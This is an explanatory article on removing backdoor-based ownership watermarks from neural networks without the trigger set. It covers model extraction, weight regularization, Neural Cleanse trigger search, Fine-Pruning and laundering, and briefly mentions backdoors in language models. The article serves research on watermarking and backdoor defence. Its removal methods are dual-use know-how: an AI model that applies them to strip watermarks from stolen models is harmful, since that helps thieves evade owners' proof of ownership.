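# Removing backdoor-based ownership watermarks from neural networks without the trigger set

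## How a backdoor serves as an ownership watermark

A trained neural network is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who gets hold of the file can run the model. Producing the weights takes labelled data, computing power and expert staff, but copying them takes almost no effort. A watermark is a mark that the owner builds into the model to recognise a copy later, much as a photographer puts a logo on a picture.

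The first neural network watermark, which Uchida and colleagues published in 2017, hid a signature in the model's weights. The owner needs the suspect model's weights to read it (white-box access), and a thief who runs a stolen model behind a web service has no reason to hand them over unless sued. A backdoor-based watermark requires only black-box access, because the owner checks for it by sending the service chosen inputs and looking at the answers. Researchers studying removal try to determine whether someone with a stolen copy can get rid of the mark without learning which inputs the owner chose.

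### From backdoor to watermark

A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that makes a model give a preset output for particular inputs while handling other inputs normally. Researchers first studied backdoors as a form of attack. *Neural Network Laundering* (2020) describes an example from the 2017 BadNets work, in which a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made a network misclassify more than 90% of stop signs. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) explains that an attacker can plant a backdoor by making a small set of trigger inputs, labelling them with the class the network should output, and adding them to the training data. Large networks have far more parameters than their main task needs, so they can learn the backdoor as well.

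An owner can do the same thing for a different reason. Beat Buesser of IBM Research, in Dark Reading's *Companies Borrow Attack Technique to Watermark Machine Learning Models*, called the malicious and the protective use "two sides of the same technique". Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, reduced eleven published schemes to one common recipe:

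1. The owner makes some trigger inputs that look unlike the ordinary training data.
2. The owner gives each one a preset label, which is deliberately wrong. Inputs and labels together form the trigger set.
3. The owner trains the model on the ordinary data and the trigger set together.
4. The owner puts the model to use and keeps the trigger set secret.
5. On finding a suspect model, the owner sends it the triggers and counts how many preset labels come back.

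Step 3 is ordinary training on a slightly larger dataset. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(y, f_\theta(x)), \qquad x \in D_{\text{train}} \cup D_{\text{wm}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_\theta$ for the model, $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss and $D_{\text{wm}}$ for the trigger set. One loss and one set of weights serve both the main task and the watermark, so a thief has no separate component to find and delete.

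The answers count as evidence because the preset labels are wrong. Any competent classifier would label a marked picture of a car "car", but a model without the watermark will almost always fail to give the preset label "airplane". Watermark retention is the share of triggers that still receive the preset label, and the clean-model rate is the same share for a model that never had the watermark. The owner's case depends on the gap between them. With random labels, the clean-model rate should be near one over the number of classes, so matching many triggers by chance is very unlikely. For ten trigger images, UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, put the odds of a chance match at 1 in 10 billion, which is what ten independent guesses among ten classes would give.

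### Patterns and lists

Which removal attacks might work depends a good deal on what the triggers look like. The early schemes used three kinds of trigger. *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, an IBM patent (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), illustrates each with a classifier that should output "airplane".

The simplest kind of trigger adds content to images from the training data. For example, the owner prints the word "TEST" on photographs of cars and relabels them as airplanes. The chipmaker NXP offers developers a tool that works similarly, combining images from one class with the owner's secret drawing.

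Noise triggers replace the word with meaningless Gaussian noise. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested a version in which the owner draws the noise once and adds the same noise to every marked image. According to the patent, the network may either memorise this particular noise or generalise to any noise from the same distribution. Generalising would be awkward for the owner, because a stranger who happened to add Gaussian noise to a picture could then trigger the watermark.

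Trigger images can be unrelated to the model's task. In the patent's example, the protected model learns to classify a handwritten "1" as an airplane. Other owners use abstract pictures, each with its own arbitrary label.

A word or a fixed speckle is a pattern, and it works on any input. The owner can stamp it on a photograph the model has never seen and still expect "airplane". A set of abstract pictures is a fixed list. Shafieinejad and colleagues draw out what follows for testing: they check content and noise watermarks on freshly marked images, but for abstract images the test set has to be the very pictures used in training. The labels differ as well. Every stamped image goes to a single class, while the abstract pictures are spread over many. (Handwritten ones fall somewhere in between. They form a class of images, so a new "1" may well work too.)

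If one small change pushes every image towards the same class, an attacker may find it by searching through possible changes. A list of unrelated images has no such shared feature, so finding one image doesn't help the attacker find the next. Tools built against malicious backdoors mostly look for patterns, and Aiken and colleagues note that the backdoor-removal literature seldom deals with unrelated images.

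### The Zhang and Adi schemes

Two schemes from 2018 became the standard targets for removal attacks. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presented all three kinds of trigger; later papers cite it under Zhang's name. Four of the researchers also filed the IBM patent, which details the embedding procedure. The owner chooses a source label, such as automobile, and a target label, such as airplane. A program picks training images with the source label, adds the mark and relabels them with the target. The network then trains on the marked images together with the original data. Because unmarked cars keep their true label, the network has to learn that the mark changes the label.

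Molloy and colleagues reported that they could verify ownership of every protected model they tested on two image benchmarks, and that the models lost no accuracy on normal inputs. They also reported that the watermark withstood fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on much less data), pruning (deleting some of the parameters) and model inversion (reconstructing inputs from the model).

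*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes the other scheme. Its trigger set is a list of 100 abstract images, each labelled with a randomly chosen class. For example, one swirl of shapes is labelled "automobile". Because the labels are random, someone who learns a few of the entries learns nothing about the rest. During training, the authors add two trigger images to every batch of ordinary ones. They tried this both on a network that had already finished its main training and on one trained with the triggers from the start.

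Neither version lowered clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary test images) on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. It was 93.42% without a watermark, 93.81% with one embedded from the start and 93.65% with one added afterwards. Both watermarked networks gave the preset label to all 100 triggers, while the unwatermarked network did so for 7% of them. The rate for unwatermarked networks was 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and zero on ImageNet, which has about a thousand.

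Adi and colleagues then attacked their own watermark by fine-tuning, assuming the thief had as many training examples and made as many passes over them as the owner. Two of the four procedures continued from the existing weights and updated either the last layer or the whole network. The other two first replaced the last layer with random weights, then trained either that layer alone or the whole network. A watermark embedded from the start of training kept roughly the same retention under all four. A watermark added after training was weaker, and on CIFAR-100, resetting the last layer and retraining the whole network sharply reduced its retention.

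In another test, the thief planted a second set of 100 triggers in a model that already contained the owner's set. After retraining with a new last layer, the model gave the assigned labels to far fewer of the thief's triggers but still gave them to the owner's.

Moving the model to a new task damaged the watermark more. Retention fell to 72% when a CIFAR-10 model was retrained on the related STL-10 dataset and to 62% when a CIFAR-100 model was. An ImageNet model retrained on CIFAR-10 kept 24%. That is still far above a clean-model rate of zero, but the results somewhat overstate what an owner could verify by only querying a web service. A new task usually means new output classes, so the check involved putting back the saved original output layer, which such an owner cannot do.

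A less obvious limit of the fine-tuning tests is their low learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. All the tests used the final rate of the original training, which had started at 0.1 and been cut tenfold twice, to 0.001. The experiments therefore show only that the watermark survives gentle fine-tuning with plenty of data. Ngo and colleagues list later work that removed such watermarks by fine-tuning, and they add that honest customers can unintentionally weaken the watermark when they adapt a model to their own data.

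### The unremovability game and the persistence claim

Adi and colleagues also defined "hard to remove" precisely. Their definition uses a game between an owner and an attacker, a technique borrowed from cryptography.

Let $f$ be the true labelling of inputs, and let $\mathcal{O}^f$ be an oracle that returns the true label of any input. Let $M$ be a model without a watermark and $\hat M$ its watermarked version. The marking key $\mathsf{mk}$ contains the trigger set. The verification key $\mathsf{vk}$ is public and contains cryptographic commitments to the triggers and labels, which keep them hidden and prevent the owner from changing them later. Publishing the commitments in advance prevents an owner from inventing triggers after seeing somebody else's model. The game runs as follows.

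1. The owner computes $(M, \hat M, \mathsf{mk}, \mathsf{vk})$.
2. The attacker runs an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ and obtains $\tilde M \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{O}^f, \hat M, \mathsf{vk})$.
3. The attacker wins if both of these hold:

$$\Pr_{x \in D}[\text{Classify}(M,x) = f(x)] \approx \Pr_{x \in D}[\text{Classify}(\tilde M,x) = f(x)]$$

$$\text{Verify}(\mathsf{mk}, \mathsf{vk}, \tilde M) = 0.$$

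The attacker receives the watermarked model, the sealed envelopes and as many true labels as it has time to obtain. It must return a model that is about as accurate as an unmarked one but fails the ownership check. A watermark is unremovable if every algorithm with a reasonable (polynomial) running time has only a negligible chance of succeeding.

Verify returns 1 when the model gives the preset label to all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the triggers, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the definitions allow for an accurate model. With 100 triggers and an $\varepsilon$ of 5%, an attacker can make verification fail by reducing the number of triggers that get the preset label to 90, even though an independently trained model would match far fewer. Shafieinejad and colleagues therefore aim for the stricter goal of reducing matches to the level of chance.

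Behind the game stands a claim about backdoors, which Adi and colleagues call persistency. Write $T$ for the set of trigger inputs, and call a model $\varepsilon$-accurate if it errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. Suppose that some algorithm removes the backdoor from $\hat M$ in time $t$:

$$\tilde M \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{O}^f, \hat M), \quad \tilde M \text{ is } \varepsilon\text{-accurate and correct on at least } (1-\varepsilon)|T| \text{ triggers.}$$

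Then, for any model $N$ whatsoever,

$$\tilde N \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{O}^f, N) \text{ is also } \varepsilon\text{-accurate, in the same time } t.$$

The model $N$ may be useless, such as a network of random weights. The claim therefore means that any procedure able to remove the backdoor could also produce a good model from scratch, so the thief saves no time by starting from the stolen one. The claim allows for two cases that no watermark could prevent. An attacker can always submit a useless model without a backdoor, and an attacker with enough time and labels can always train a new model.

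The theorem establishes less than its notation suggests. It shows that a secure watermark follows if strong backdoors exist, and persistency is already part of the definition of a strong backdoor. It does not show that 100 abstract images trained into a real network form a strong backdoor; the evidence for that comes from the fine-tuning experiments. Shafieinejad and colleagues object that the claim is "not supported with proofs" and offer as a counterexample an attack that trains a fresh model on the stolen model's answers without using the true labels.

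The counterexample defeats the claim as worded, because the same procedure applied to a worthless $N$ would only copy its worthless answers. It does less harm to the idea behind the claim. By the authors' own account the black-box version of their attack takes about as long as training a network, so it is the labels that the thief saves. (Their white-box version is considerably quicker.)

Later schemes come with proofs of robustness against a limited kind of attack. Ngo and colleagues describe a certified watermark by Bansal and colleagues that provably survives any change to the weights within a certain distance, but the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes. Ngo and colleagues conclude that no complete guarantee of robustness is available for backdoor-based watermarks. Lee and colleagues ran six existing attacks against eleven schemes, and every scheme failed against at least two of the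 attacks.

### What the attacker has, and what is missing

The game gives the attacker unlimited true labels but limited time. Real thieves are more likely to have few true labels and plenty of time, and in the attack papers the attacker starts with less than the game provides. The attacker does not have the trigger set in any of the situations below.

| Access to the model | Data in hand | What the attacker can try |
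|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Unlabelled inputs of the right kind | Train a replacement on the model's answers |
| Weights | Unlabelled inputs of the right kind | Alter the copy, with its own answers as labels |
| Weights | A small labelled set | Fine-tune the copy, or search it for the trigger |
| Weights | None | Recover substitute data from the weights |

Shafieinejad and colleagues used unlabelled inputs, once with access only to the model's answers and once with access to its weights. Aiken and colleagues give the attacker the weights and a labelled set that can be smaller than 1% of the original training data. Lee and colleagues give the attacker the weights and half of a test set, which doesn't overlap with the owner's training data. Aiken's attacker assumes the model has a watermark without knowing whether it does, while Lee's stronger attacker knows which scheme the owner used and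 how it generates triggers, but not the triggers themselves.

Owners keep the trigger set secret because anyone who has it can easily remove the watermark. A thief who knew that the mark was the word "TEST" could print it on some pictures of cars, label them "car" and train the model on them a little longer. If the triggers were abstract images, which have no true class, almost any labels other than the preset ones would work. Adi and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary ownership check reveals the triggers, and that anyone who has seen them can retrain the model on them. They regard this as acceptable when the check takes place before a judge who keeps the triggers confidential. For public checks, they suggest planting several trigger sets and using one per check, or proving ownership through a cryptographic protocol that doesn't reveal the triggers.

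Without the triggers, the thief cannot target the watermark directly. They can either reconstruct inputs that resemble the triggers or change the model broadly enough to remove its unknown trigger responses while preserving its performance on the main task. It is also hard to know when to stop, because only the owner has the triggers needed to test directly whether the watermark is gone.

### When removal pays

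Stripping a watermark makes sense only if the thief ends up with something better than honest work would have produced. Let $D_A$ be the attacker's own data and $S(D_A)$ the best model the attacker could train on it from scratch. Removal pays when

$$\text{accuracy}(\tilde M) > \text{accuracy}(S(D_A)),$$

with the watermark gone from $\tilde M$. This is the data bound. A thief with as much labelled data as the owner has little reason to steal, at least if computing time is cheap. At the other extreme, a thief with a handful of images has every reason to steal, but may wreck the model while cleaning it. The interesting attacks lie in the stretch between. Two papers announce as much in their titles, *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) and *Neural Dehydration* (2023), whose subtitle also specifies limited data.

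Some defenders of watermarks have used a version of the bound to dismiss removal as a threat. Guo and Potkonjak, who proposed an early content-based scheme, argued that removing a watermark by retraining takes about as many resources as training, so anyone who had them would have built their own model. Shafieinejad and colleagues reply that this leaves out the work that goes into the data. They cite a 2016 industry survey in which data scientists said they spent around 80% of their working time preparing and managing data. In their own experiments, the attacker has as many images as the owner and lacks only the labels, which the stolen model supplies.

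A thief may also accept some loss of accuracy to avoid the computing cost of training a model. Lee and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier that took up to several weeks to train on a single graphics card of the time. However, training from scratch is probably too weak a baseline for judging whether theft is worthwhile. Adi and colleagues observed in 2018 that laboratories regularly release strong pre-trained models for free. Someone with a small dataset can legally fine-tune one of those, so stealing a model and removing its watermark is worthwhile only if the result performs better.

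## Removal with unlabelled data: letting the watermarked model label its own replacement

A thief who has no labelled data can collect unlabelled images and use the stolen model's predictions as training labels, because the model classifies ordinary inputs well. Shafieinejad and colleagues use this method in two removal attacks. The black-box attack trains a new network from scratch, while the white-box attack starts from the stolen weights.

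The black-box attack is a case of model extraction, which means training a new model on another model's answers to many queries:

1. The attacker collects unlabelled inputs of the kind the stolen model handles.
2. The attacker sends each one to the model and records the class that comes back.
3. The attacker trains a network with random starting weights on these pairs until its accuracy levels off.

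The attacker needs only the class the model predicts for each input, so the attack still works when the model's class probabilities are hidden. Some researchers had proposed hiding them as a defence against extraction.

The first experiments took 20,000 to 30,000 queries, and a later one on CIFAR-100 took 50,000. Zhang et al. had expected extraction to take far more, citing earlier work on a small network that needed about 100 queries per parameter. At that rate, the CIFAR-100 network, with 0.46 million parameters, would have needed 46 million queries. But that rate was for recovering the parameters themselves, and a thief only needs a network that behaves much the same.

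### Why the backdoor stays behind

Shafieinejad and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a watermark divides the inputs into two separate distributions. The model classifies ordinary inputs correctly and triggers deliberately wrongly, and the attacker draws queries only from the ordinary ones. Write $Q$ for the distribution of the queries, $\hat M$ for the watermarked model and $\ell$ for the training loss on one input. The attacker's new weights are then

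$$\tilde\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), \hat M(x))\big].$$

This formula depends on the stolen model $\hat M$ only through its answers on $Q$. Suppose an unwatermarked model $M$ would give the same answer as $\hat M$ to every query. The thief would then get the same training set from either model, and training with the same random seed would produce the same network. That network can't have learned the preset labels from $\hat M$, so it will match them only as often as a clean model does. In practice, $M$ and $\hat M$ disagree on some ordinary inputs, and anything the copy learns about the watermark must come from those disagreements.

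The best direct evidence comes from malicious backdoors. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted four standard backdoors in a large ImageNet classifier, then trained a smaller network on its answers to clean images. This is called knowledge distillation, with the large network as teacher and the small one as student. The attack success rate was at least 97.7% in the teacher and at most 0.8% in the student. For three of the four backdoors, the student's rate was about 0.1%, which is what guessing among a thousand classes would give. The student also learned partly from true labels, so it had slightly more help than a thief with only unlabelled data would have.

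For each backdoor, they also picked out the four channels in the teacher that contributed most to the preset class on triggered images, then measured how much those channels contributed on 20,000 random clean images. None of the four backdoors' channels ranked above roughly the 21st percentile of ordinary channels, and the channels for one backdoor, which slightly warps the image, ranked below the first percentile. Clean queries barely use the parts of the network that carry the backdoor, so the teacher's answers contain little trace of it.

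Distillation on clean data also weakens backdoors in language models. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tested existing backdoors, including one triggered by a rare token, and found success rates of around 20% in the teachers and below 6% in the students. The teachers' backdoors were already weak, so the drop is less striking than the one on ImageNet.

All of this depends on where the queries come from. A thief with no images might generate some, and one well-known way is to train a generator to find inputs on which the teacher and student disagree most. This trains the student to match the teacher over the entire input space, including the triggers, so without an extra restraint the student learns the backdoor too. *DHBE* (2023), a method for erasing backdoors without data, uses such a generator and adds that restraint.

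### Starting from the stolen weights

The white-box attack, by contrast, starts from a network that already contains the watermark. Adi and colleagues' fine-tuning tests showed that leaving triggers out of the training data doesn't reliably remove it.

Shafieinejad and colleagues therefore added a first phase whose job is to damage the watermark. It uses L2 regularization, a standard remedy for overfitting that adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. With penalty strength $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta$, one step of training becomes

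$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

The first term shrinks every weight by the same small proportion, and the second restores the weights needed to fit the current training data. Those data contain no triggers, so the second term doesn't restore a weight that matters only for triggers. After $k$ steps, such a weight has shrunk to $(1-2\eta\lambda)^k$ of its original size. If each step removed 0.1% of the weight, less than 1% would remain after 5,000 steps.

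This picture is idealised, because many weights in a real network serve both the main task and the watermark, and the penalty damages both. Shafieinejad and colleagues argue more loosely that triggers are outliers which the network had to overfit to memorise, so a remedy for overfitting should undo the memorising. Later channel measurements by Lee, Kim and colleagues give the idea some support, at least for backdoors that alter an image, since ordinary data would fail to restore little-used channels.

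The researchers applied the penalty to every layer because they did not know which ones held the watermark. It removed the watermark and also lowered accuracy, which is why there is a second phase. The attacker now fine-tunes the damaged network on at least ten times as many inputs, with labels from the original stolen model, until its accuracy is close to the original's. (In the experiments, the first phase ended when retention on the triggers was low enough, which a real thief could not measure.)

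### How much of the watermark went

Shafieinejad and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger (added content, fixed noise and abstract images) on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains photographs. They gave half of each training set to the owner and the other half, without labels, to the attacker, so each side had 30,000 digits or 25,000 photographs. They also gave the attacker the same network architecture as the owner, which they expected to make the watermark harder to remove because backdoors would pass more easily between similar networks.

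Before the attack, the CIFAR-10 models gave the preset label to about 100% of the triggers. The retention and accuracy figures below are for the black-box attack, and the times are in minutes.

| Dataset and trigger | Retention afterwards | Accuracy loss | Owner's training | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, content | 9.6% | 0.3% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.59 |
| MNIST, noise | 8.5% | 0.2% | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
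| MNIST, abstract | 8.6% | 0.2% | 2.6 | 5 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, content | 8.1% | 3.7% | 166 | 244 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 3.4% | 2.4% | 178 | 208 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, abstract | 20% | 3% | 112 | 158 | 33 |
| CIFAR-100, abstract | 1% | 1.2% | 203 | 177 | 10 |

Six of the seven results are at or below chance, which is 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred. The exception is the abstract-image watermark on CIFAR-10, at twice the chance rate. If the trigger set had 100 images, as in Adi and colleagues' original scheme, random guesses would match 20 or more of them only about once in 500 attempts. An owner might cite that as evidence in court, but it is far below the near-perfect match that Adi and colleagues' verification requires.

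For content and noise triggers, chance is probably too lenient a standard. A clean model usually classifies a marked image correctly, so it could assign the watermark's label well under 10% of the time. The 8.1% for content triggers on CIFAR-10 may therefore mean that a little of the watermark remains.

On CIFAR-10, the black-box attack took 158 to 244 minutes, longer than the owner's own training. The white-box attack, which uses the model's weights, took 20 to 33 minutes. On CIFAR-100, the white-box attack was more than seventeen times as fast as the black-box attack. These times are for reaching the same accuracy, and a longer second phase can make the white-box model more accurate than the black-box one.

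A larger study from the same university suggests that extraction is useful but doesn't work against every scheme. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested many removal attacks, including extraction, against eleven watermarking schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each scheme failed against at least one attack, but no single existing attack removed every watermark. Combinations of attacks did remove them all. Some of the schemes don't use backdoors, and there is less reason to expect a copy to lose those watermarks.

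### How public were the public data?

Shafieinejad and colleagues write that the black-box attack relies solely on public information. This is right in the sense that the attacker sees no true labels, no triggers and none of the owner's training images, at least on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the attacker's images are the other half of the owner's benchmark. Even with the labels removed, each image belongs to one of the ten classes, in roughly equal numbers and in the same format, because somebody selected them that way. A thief who scraped pictures from the web would get a messier collection, with many images that belong to no class.

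The CIFAR-100 experiment favoured the thief even more. Keeping the owner's and the thief's images separate would have reduced accuracy by 10%, so the researchers let them overlap. The CIFAR-100 row therefore gives results for a thief who has some of the owner's training images but not their labels.

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the realistic case. It presents a defence against malicious backdoors that works much like the white-box attack. The method replaces some of the suspect network's weights with random values, from 1% in the early layers to 27% in the late ones, then trains the resulting network to match the original's outputs on 2,500 unlabelled images. More weights are reset in the late layers because this breaks the link between the trigger and its preset class while preserving most of the useful structure.

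With images from CIFAR-10 itself, the average attack success rate over six backdoors fell from 97.2% to 3.7%, and accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of correctly labelled images left the average attack success rate at 21.3%, so damaging the weights first did more to remove these backdoors than having correct labels.

With images from elsewhere, the results were patchier:

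| Unlabelled images | Average attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (same dataset) | 3.7% | 91.6% |
| Traffic signs | 18.0% | 82.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, small photographs | 15.3% | 91.1% |
| Larger set covering 1,000 classes | 9.7% | 92.0% |

Photographs of other things were good enough to preserve accuracy, but they worked less well for removal, with some outright failures that are not visible in the averages. A backdoor triggered by faint random noise still worked 61.8% of the time after training on Tiny-ImageNet, and one triggered by warping still worked 83.9% of the time after training on traffic signs. For some of the subtler triggers, adding more outside images made removal less effective.

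Pang and colleagues suspect that some photographs from the internet contain light noise resembling the trigger, and that the simple shapes of road signs set off the warping backdoor. If so, the backdoor can pass to the copy, because the original model gives these images the preset label and the copy trains on it. A noise-based ownership watermark might survive in the same way, though Pang and colleagues did not test ownership watermarks, and none of their backdoors used a set of unrelated images as triggers.

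Training on only the model's top class, rather than its full probabilities, also reduces accuracy more when the images come from a different dataset. Pang and colleagues found a difference of about one percentage point with CIFAR-10 images and 2.3 points with Tiny-ImageNet images. An image of something outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes has no correct label, so the full probabilities carry more information than the top class alone. Hiding the probabilities would somewhat slow down a thief with poor data, but it wouldn't stop the attack.

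So the thief can do without labels much more easily than without suitable images. Some attackers will have a few labels as well. In a 2019 workshop paper on unlabelled data for watermark removal, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the stolen model on both labelled and unlabelled images. According to Shafieinejad and colleagues, the labelled portion was 20% to 80%, which is a lot for a thief to have. *REFIT* (2019) also optionally adds unlabelled data from other sources to fine-tuning.

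### The owner's accuracy and what survives extraction

Shafieinejad and colleagues also ran the black-box attack at successive points in the watermarked model's training and measured how much of the watermark each extracted copy kept. Copies kept less of it as the watermarked model became more accurate.

Their explanation uses the content watermark on MNIST. The marked images make up 10% of the training data and all have the same preset label, for example "2". Genuine 2s make up about another 10%, so roughly a fifth of the training examples are labelled "2". A half-trained network reflects this imbalance before it can reliably tell the digits apart, so it labels too many ordinary images "2". The copy is trained on those labels and acquires the same bias. With further training, the watermarked network's bias fades, and the watermark becomes less likely to transfer to the copy.

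Some of the retention in those early copies is therefore weak evidence of ownership, because a network that tends to predict "2" in general will give the preset label to some marked images without having learned anything about the mark.

Shafieinejad and colleagues conclude that extraction would work against any perfectly accurate model, because only the original model's mistakes on ordinary inputs can transfer the watermark to the new model. This follows from the formula above if the queries contain no triggers. They also say that a model cannot have both a resilient backdoor and high accuracy, since in their experiments much of the watermark survived only when the mistakes were quite large.

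The stronger conclusion hasn't held up. Lee, Kim and colleagues built a backdoor from patterns that already occur in ordinary photographs, relabelling the 3% of training images that contained the pattern. The ImageNet teacher's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.6%, yet the backdoor still worked 96.7% of the time in the student. When they removed every image of the preset class from the queries in a smaller test, the backdoor's success rate in the student fell to zero. The teacher's mistakes carried the backdoor to the student, as Shafieinejad and colleagues had reasoned, but a few well-placed mistakes were enough.

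## Removal by rebuilding the trigger: neural network laundering

A thief who trains a replacement on the stolen model's answers needs tens of thousands of suitable images. Aiken and colleagues consider a thief who has only a few hundred. That is too few to train a good network, so the thief has to repair the stolen one. Their attack, which they call laundering, searches the model for a pattern that acts like the owner's trigger, disables the parts of the network that respond to it, and retrains the rest to ignore it. (They describe this thief as a "black-box adversary", which is confusing, because the thief has the weights. What the thief lacks is any knowledge of the triggers.)

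Laundering searches for the trigger using a method from a defence against malicious backdoors. Wang, Yao and colleagues developed that defence in *Neural Cleanse* for people who receive a trained network from someone they don't trust. The method can also help a thief, because the owner's watermark is itself a backdoor.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Making a network classify every picture as "airplane" normally requires changing a large part of each picture. In a backdoored network, adding a small white square in the corner may be enough. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that requires an unusually small change, which suggests a backdoor.

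The search describes a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which has a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which has a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern covers each pixel. Applying them to an image $x$ gives a new image $x' = A(x, m, \Delta)$, where

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ the colour channel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. For a candidate class $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, the search then solves

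$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X.$$

The first term falls as the altered images move into class $y_t$. The second term penalizes size by adding up the mask values, so a solid four-by-four-pixel square has size 16. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the altered images are still classified as $y_t$.

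The defender doesn't know the preset class, so the search runs once for each class. For the preset class, the true trigger is itself a possible solution, so the smallest solution should be no larger. Other classes have no such trigger and usually need much larger masks. To decide whether a mask is unusually small, the defender takes the distance between its size and the median mask size, then divides it by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. The defender treats a result above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. All six backdoored networks in the tests scored above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2.

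This works best when the trigger is small and affects every image. On traffic-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, detection failed once the square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14, because its mask no longer stood out, and a noise watermark covers the whole picture. The basic search can also miss a trigger that works on only one class of images. Searching every pair of classes separately can find such a trigger but takes more computation. In the Zhang scheme, the owner marks images from a single source class, so those watermarks may work only on that class.

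### Pruning without a trigger

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) attacks a backdoor without looking for its trigger. It relies on the fact that in many backdoored networks, some neurons (the units that make up a network's layers) have an output, or activation, near zero on clean images but high on triggered ones. Fine-tuning on clean images barely changes these neurons, because training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the current data, and their weights have almost none. This may partly explain why Adi and colleagues' watermark withstood fine-tuning.

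Fine-Pruning runs clean inputs through the network and ranks the neurons in one late layer by their average activation. It deletes them one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls below a set limit, then fine-tunes the remaining network. On a speech recogniser, fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5%, and pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced it to 2%. On a traffic-sign detector, the rate fell from 99.1% to 92.1% with fine-tuning alone and to 28.8% with both. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the traffic-sign backdoor, so its rate is harder to bring near zero.

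Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can evade pruning by forcing a backdoor into the same neurons that clean images use. When they pruned a face recogniser with such a backdoor, its accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working. However, fine-tuning on clean images updates those neurons and so can weaken the backdoor. Combining pruning with fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero.

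### The three steps of laundering

Laundering also removes neurons, but it selects them by their response to a rebuilt trigger, whereas Fine-Pruning selects neurons that activate weakly on clean images.

1. **Rebuild.** The thief runs the Neural Cleanse search and stamps the resulting patterns onto their own images.
2. **Reset.** The thief runs the stamped and unstamped images through the network and compares each neuron's average activation. If a neuron responds much more strongly to the stamped images, the thief sets its incoming weights to zero and keeps them there. In convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, the thief resets a filter's whole output channel at once.
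3. **Retrain.** The thief trains the network on the clean and the stamped images, giving both their correct labels. This restores accuracy lost in the second step and teaches the network to ignore the pattern.

The thief can then search the retrained network again and repeat the process. The labels can come from people or the stolen model, so Lukas and colleagues list laundering among the attacks that need only unlabelled images of the right kind.

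The 2020 paper describes the second step in two incompatible ways. Write $\bar a_v^{W}$ for neuron $v$'s average activation on stamped images, $\bar a_v^{N}$ for its average on normal images and $\tau$ for a threshold, which has one value for convolutional layers and another for dense ones. According to the text, the thief resets the neuron when

$$\bar a_v^{W} - \bar a_v^{N} > \tau.$$

The printed algorithm calculates this difference but never uses it. Instead, it resets a neuron when $\bar a_v^{N} > \tau$. This would remove the neurons that respond most strongly to ordinary images, which the main task often needs, regardless of how they respond to the rebuilt trigger. The condition is almost certainly a misprint, because Aiken and colleagues later refer to the line with the difference when they explain how the attack finds watermark neurons. The text is therefore the better guide for reimplementing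 the attack.

### Images with no correct label

The third step needs a correct label for every image, but a handwritten "1" has no correct label in a classifier of animals and vehicles. Aiken and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning leave watermarks of this kind largely intact because neither method accounts for such images. Neural Cleanse retrains the network on ordinary pictures with something added, which does little to change the network's output for an image that isn't an ordinary picture.

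Neural Cleanse also depends on one class standing out. When Aiken and colleagues rebuilt triggers for noise and unrelated-image watermarks on CIFAR-10, the preset class was hard to distinguish from the other nine. Laundering therefore treats the network as watermarked, whatever the outlier test shows.

To deal with unrelated images, the thief also trains on the rebuilt masks with no photograph underneath. Their label can be any class except the preset one, so the thief uses the outlier test in reverse and picks the class that looks least likely to be the preset one. A wrong choice could strengthen the watermark, and the thief therefore stops if the class that first looked most suspicious now looks least suspicious.

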